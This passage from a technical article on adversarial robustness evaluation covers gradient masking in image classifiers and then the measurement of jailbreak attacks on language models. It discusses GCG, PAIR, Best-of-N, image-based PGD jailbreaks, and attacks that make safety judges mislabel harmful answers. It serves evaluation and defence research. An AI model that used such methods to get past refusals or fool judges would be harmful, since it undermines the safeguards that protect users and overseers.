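| PGD, 200 steps | 74.4% | 74.2% | 1 |
| Transferred examples | 77.9% | 73.1% | 11 |
| Square Attack | 58.8% | 57.3% | 158 |
| PGD without the denoiser's gradient | 45.2% | 44.7% | 126 |
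| The same, margin loss and 1,000 steps | 43.8% | 43.6% | 11 |

Nothing looks wrong through the second run of PGD. PGD breaks more images than FGSM, and doubling the iterations breaks only one more. Random noise breaks two images that PGD misses, which is too few to mean much. An evaluator who stopped here would report about 74%.

The transferred examples break 11 images that the earlier attacks missed, which is a reason to keep looking. Comparing the two attacks' scores would not reveal this, because the transferred examples are weaker than PGD overall. Square Attack then breaks another 158 images. PGD had converged, so running it for longer is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should suspect the gradients.

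The remaining checks locate the fault. Suppose the model keeps 12% accuracy under PGD with no perturbation budget, and PGD finds only 31% of the planted examples, compared with 2% for random search. The task is hard for random search, but a working gradient attack should find far more than 31%. If PGD finds 97% of the planted examples and the unbounded attack reduces accuracy to 0% once the evaluator leaves the denoiser out of the backward pass, then the denoiser was distorting the gradient.

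The final attack misses only two of the 564 images that the model got wrong in at least one test, as is normal when a strong attack is compared with weaker ones. 43.6% is a much more useful upper bound than 74%.

Different disagreements call for different responses:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | PGD has stalled or its step size is wrong | Plot the loss at each step and change the step size |
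| Random noise breaks many images that PGD misses | The gradient near the image is zero or useless | Inspect the gradient and try a loss based on the logits |
| More iterations keep breaking images | The attack stopped too early | Continue until the curve is flat |
| Transferred examples or Square Attack break images that PGD misses | The attack omits part of the defence, or that part distorts the gradient | Attack the whole defence and replace the faulty part on the backward pass |
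| Averaged gradients beat single ones | Randomness was weakening the attack | Increase the number of samples until accuracy stops falling |
| PGD beats Square Attack by a wide margin | This is normal, but a randomised model can also cause it | Fix the random choices and compare again |
| All the attacks agree | The model is robust, or the attacks share a weakness | Plant adversarial examples and design an adaptive attack |

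Running Square Attack only on the images the model classifies correctly after PGD saves time and still gives the worst-case accuracy across the two attacks. Measuring accuracy under Square Attack alone would require running it on the full set.

The main figure to report is the worst-case accuracy over all the attacks, taken image by image, alongside the clean accuracy and the threat model. In the example, the worst-case accuracy is 43.6%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 images. Carlini and colleagues also ask for every attack's settings and how the evaluator chose them. Any comparison with an older defence should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since found for it. The report should also include the results of the planted-example test, because they let a reader judge the attack without breaking the defence.

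Finally, the evaluator should publish the code, the exact trained model and a simple script that runs the whole defence on a given input. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they did evaluating them. Publishing the altered images also helps, because the next attacker can start with the ones the model still classified correctly.

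## Language models: when attacks that use gradients are the weak ones

An attacker can change a pixel in an image by one brightness level, but text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can only swap one token for another. Gradients are a poor guide to which swap will help, even when nothing masks them. An attack that ignores gradients can therefore outperform one that uses them, even against an undefended model.

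The attacker's goal is also different. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, as part of what they call alignment, and the attacker looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets past the refusal. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer.

### Gradients and token swaps

A language model first looks up each token in a table that gives it a vector, called its embedding. After that, its computations are about as smooth as an image classifier's, so a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to an embedding. For a swap of token a for token b, this gives the estimate

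ℓ(b) − ℓ(a) ≈ ∇ℓ(eₐ) · (e_b − eₐ)

where eₐ and e_b are the two embeddings. FGSM makes the same straight-line approximation. PGD improves on it by taking shorter steps, but a text attacker can't, because the points between eₐ and e_b generally don't belong to any token.

Suppose embeddings have one dimension, and the attacker wants to raise a score of 0.5e − e³. The current token is at e = 0, and the two possible replacements are at 1 and −1. The slope at 0 is 0.5, so the gradient predicts that the token at 1 will raise the score by 0.5 and the token at −1 will lower it by 0.5. In fact, the token at 1 lowers the score by 0.5 and the token at −1 raises it by 0.5. The gradient is correct for small steps to the right, which raise the score up to a peak near e = 0.41, but there is no token in that range. An attacker who tries both tokens finds the better one in two queries.

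When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, the central inference is that the model masks its gradients. This assumes that a competent gradient attack does at least as well as one without gradients. PGD usually does on images, but no attack on text is as reliable. If a gradient-free attack finds jailbreaks that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack still made the model look too safe. But the result is not much evidence of masking, because it can easily happen on undefended models.

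*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes optimisation over tokens as close to random search and notes that human experts often find better attacks than any optimiser. The best-known gradient attack on text, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), relies heavily on trial and error. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request. That is 512 forward passes per gradient, compared with one for PGD on an image.

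### Test cases with a known answer

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that text attacks were too weak. It tested two gradient-based attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on chat conversations. Each attack could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, and succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. With the added tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an early model without alignment, 61% on LLaMA, and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same models.

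Either alignment had made Vicuna robust, or the attacks were too weak to tell. To find out, Carlini and colleagues adapted the test with guaranteed adversarial examples that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed for image models. They didn't have to alter the model, because brute force could find suitable inputs in the model as it was:

1. Take a piece of Wikipedia text after which GPT-2 nearly always produces the same token. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always produces "Obama".
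2. Put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of that text, or a random million of them if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces.
3. Choose the rarest output as the target. In the final test sets, about one sequence in a million produced it.
4. Ask the attack to find any sequence that produces the target.

The targets were harmless, but every case had a solution, so any failure was due to a weakness in the attack. The table gives the share of cases each attack solved with the same number of tokens as brute force had used, and then with more.

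| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the test includes only cases it had solved. Any case that only ARCA could solve would have been left out, so the table doesn't show that brute force is the better attack in general. Brute force also took a lot of effort, because a target with odds of one in a million takes a million random tries on average.

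The test may also have been harder than the original task, since ARCA got toxic phrases out of GPT-2 84% of the time but solved only 11% of these cases. Still, the cases were known to have solutions, and ARCA missed most of them on a model with no defence. Its 8% success rate on Vicuna therefore couldn't show that Vicuna was robust.

### Attacks through images

Some chat models also accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which enter the language model much as token embeddings do, so the attacker can again follow the gradient, making small changes to the picture. Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on four such open models, some built on Vicuna, and got the chosen toxic output every time within 500 steps. The attacks started from random images and changed them by an average Euclidean distance that ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

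The attack had no meaningful limit on how much it could change the image, and an image can produce vectors that no text produces. Its success therefore shows that alignment didn't protect the model against every input, but doesn't prove that a text attack exists. The paper conjectured that a better text attack might make an otherwise aligned model produce harmful output.

Later evaluations confirmed this. GCG appeared later in 2023, and Beyer and colleagues measured success rates of 71% to 85% with it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer aligned model. The attacks of early 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Like the first evaluations of image defences, the first evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness, as Rando and colleagues note.

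A gradient attack on text can also fail because it has the wrong objective. Many such attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. R2D2, a model trained on GCG attacks, resists other attacks with that objective fairly well, but Beyer and colleagues report that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. This may simply be because R2D2's training covered the phrase that the gradient attacks aim for, whereas the same pattern in an image classifier would point to masked gradients.

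### When a success may not be a success

For an image classifier, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound holds only if the threat model and the definition of success are exact.

Language-model tests usually have neither a perturbation budget nor a formal definition of a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a budget makes little sense when the model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the input. But without a limit, an attacker can succeed by asking the model to repeat a harmful text, which reveals no new weakness. To detect harmful output, Carlini and colleagues searched for a toxic word, but in a few cases the model had produced the word and then immediately taken it back.

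Most evaluators now let another language model, called a judge, decide whether an answer is harmful. Let s be the true success rate of an attack, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The success rate that the evaluator should expect to measure is

TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In its example, the true success rate is 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

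A false alarm from the judge counts as a successful attack, so the test can now make a model look *less* robust than it is. Taking the worst result over many attacks is the right way to score an image model, but here it gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

### How reliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of four models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' results were close to chance. The 2026 paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Combining judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

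The human labellers saw only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't describe judges in general. The sample contained few of the plain refusals that are easy to judge, and it can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. But attack success rates are based on flagged answers, and by the paper's counts the labellers found only 1,437 of the flagged answers they saw, or 22%, to be harmful (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped).

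*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If one flagged answer in four is harmful, a reported 80% becomes 20%. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates many opportunities for a false alarm. The correction is crude, however, because a request may have several flagged answers. If five flagged answers each have a one-in-four chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, at least one is harmful 76% of the time.

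Judges also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Attacks aimed at the judge made some judges label every harmful answer safe.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is more favourable. In its preliminary results, judges held up well on two sets of safety tests, HarmBench and FORTRESS, and less well on a third, Persuade, although none was reliable under every kind of change. Those changes include paraphrases and typing errors, which are probably milder than what an attack does to a model's output, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict. Neither result makes it safe to assume a judge will work on a new attack. When Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, the judges' success rates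 differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

### One try or many

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. An attack's success rate therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

Giving one attack more tries than another can produce a false disagreement between attacks of different order. An earlier study reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B for Generation Exploitation, an attack without gradients that varies how the model samples its answers, and 31% for GCG, which uses gradients. On an image classifier, such a gap would strongly suggest gradient masking. Here, Chouldechova and colleagues found that Generation Exploitation had used the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG got only one. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, the chance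 of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

An attack's average success rate on a single try is not enough to predict its success rate over many tries. Suppose one model always answers two harmful requests out of ten and never answers the other eight, while a second model answers each of the ten requests 20% of the time. The single-try success rate is 20% for both. After 49 tries per request, the attack has still succeeded on only 20% of requests to the first model, but on more than 99.9% of requests to the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the success rate over 49 tries rose.

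They also asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times without any attack. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, with a different judge, so new attacks should have to beat simple repetition. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because some of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

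The number of tries can even change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single try was ahead after 15. They predict the success rate after N tries, R(N), from the rate after a smaller number n:

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)ᵃ

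The exponent a depends on how the attack's chance of success varies between requests, and is small when the attack has almost no chance on many of them. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 tries for a = 0.4 and 68% for a = 0.1. With 100 tries per request, the predictions for 1,000 tries had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

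The formula assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so it extrapolates from false alarms as well as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 392 tries against a model that never gives a harmful answer will also produce a measured success rate of 98%.

### Repeating and comparing tests

Small technical choices also change the score. Beyer and colleagues measured scores from 71% to 85% for GCG on one model when they varied only details such as the format of the conversation, the filter for unusable tokens and the model's numerical precision. Test sets are also small, typically 100 to 500 requests, so the scores are imprecise. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

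Researchers can usually download the exact image model that an earlier paper attacked. But many leading language models are available only through a company's servers, and Rando and colleagues point out that companies change them without notice, so a second evaluator may be testing a different system.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Beyer and colleagues ask evaluators to compare attacks at equal effort or equal success, report results from several judges, and check about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. They concede that larger tests would require more resources, and attacks on text already need hundreds of thousands of queries per request.

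Rando and colleagues suggest that scientific work should concentrate on narrower, formally defined problems, such as ones that limit how much of a sentence the attacker may change. Some tests of AI agents already have a success criterion that software can check, such as whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. The objection to narrow problems is that real attackers face no such limits, but this was equally true of the pixel budgets used for images.
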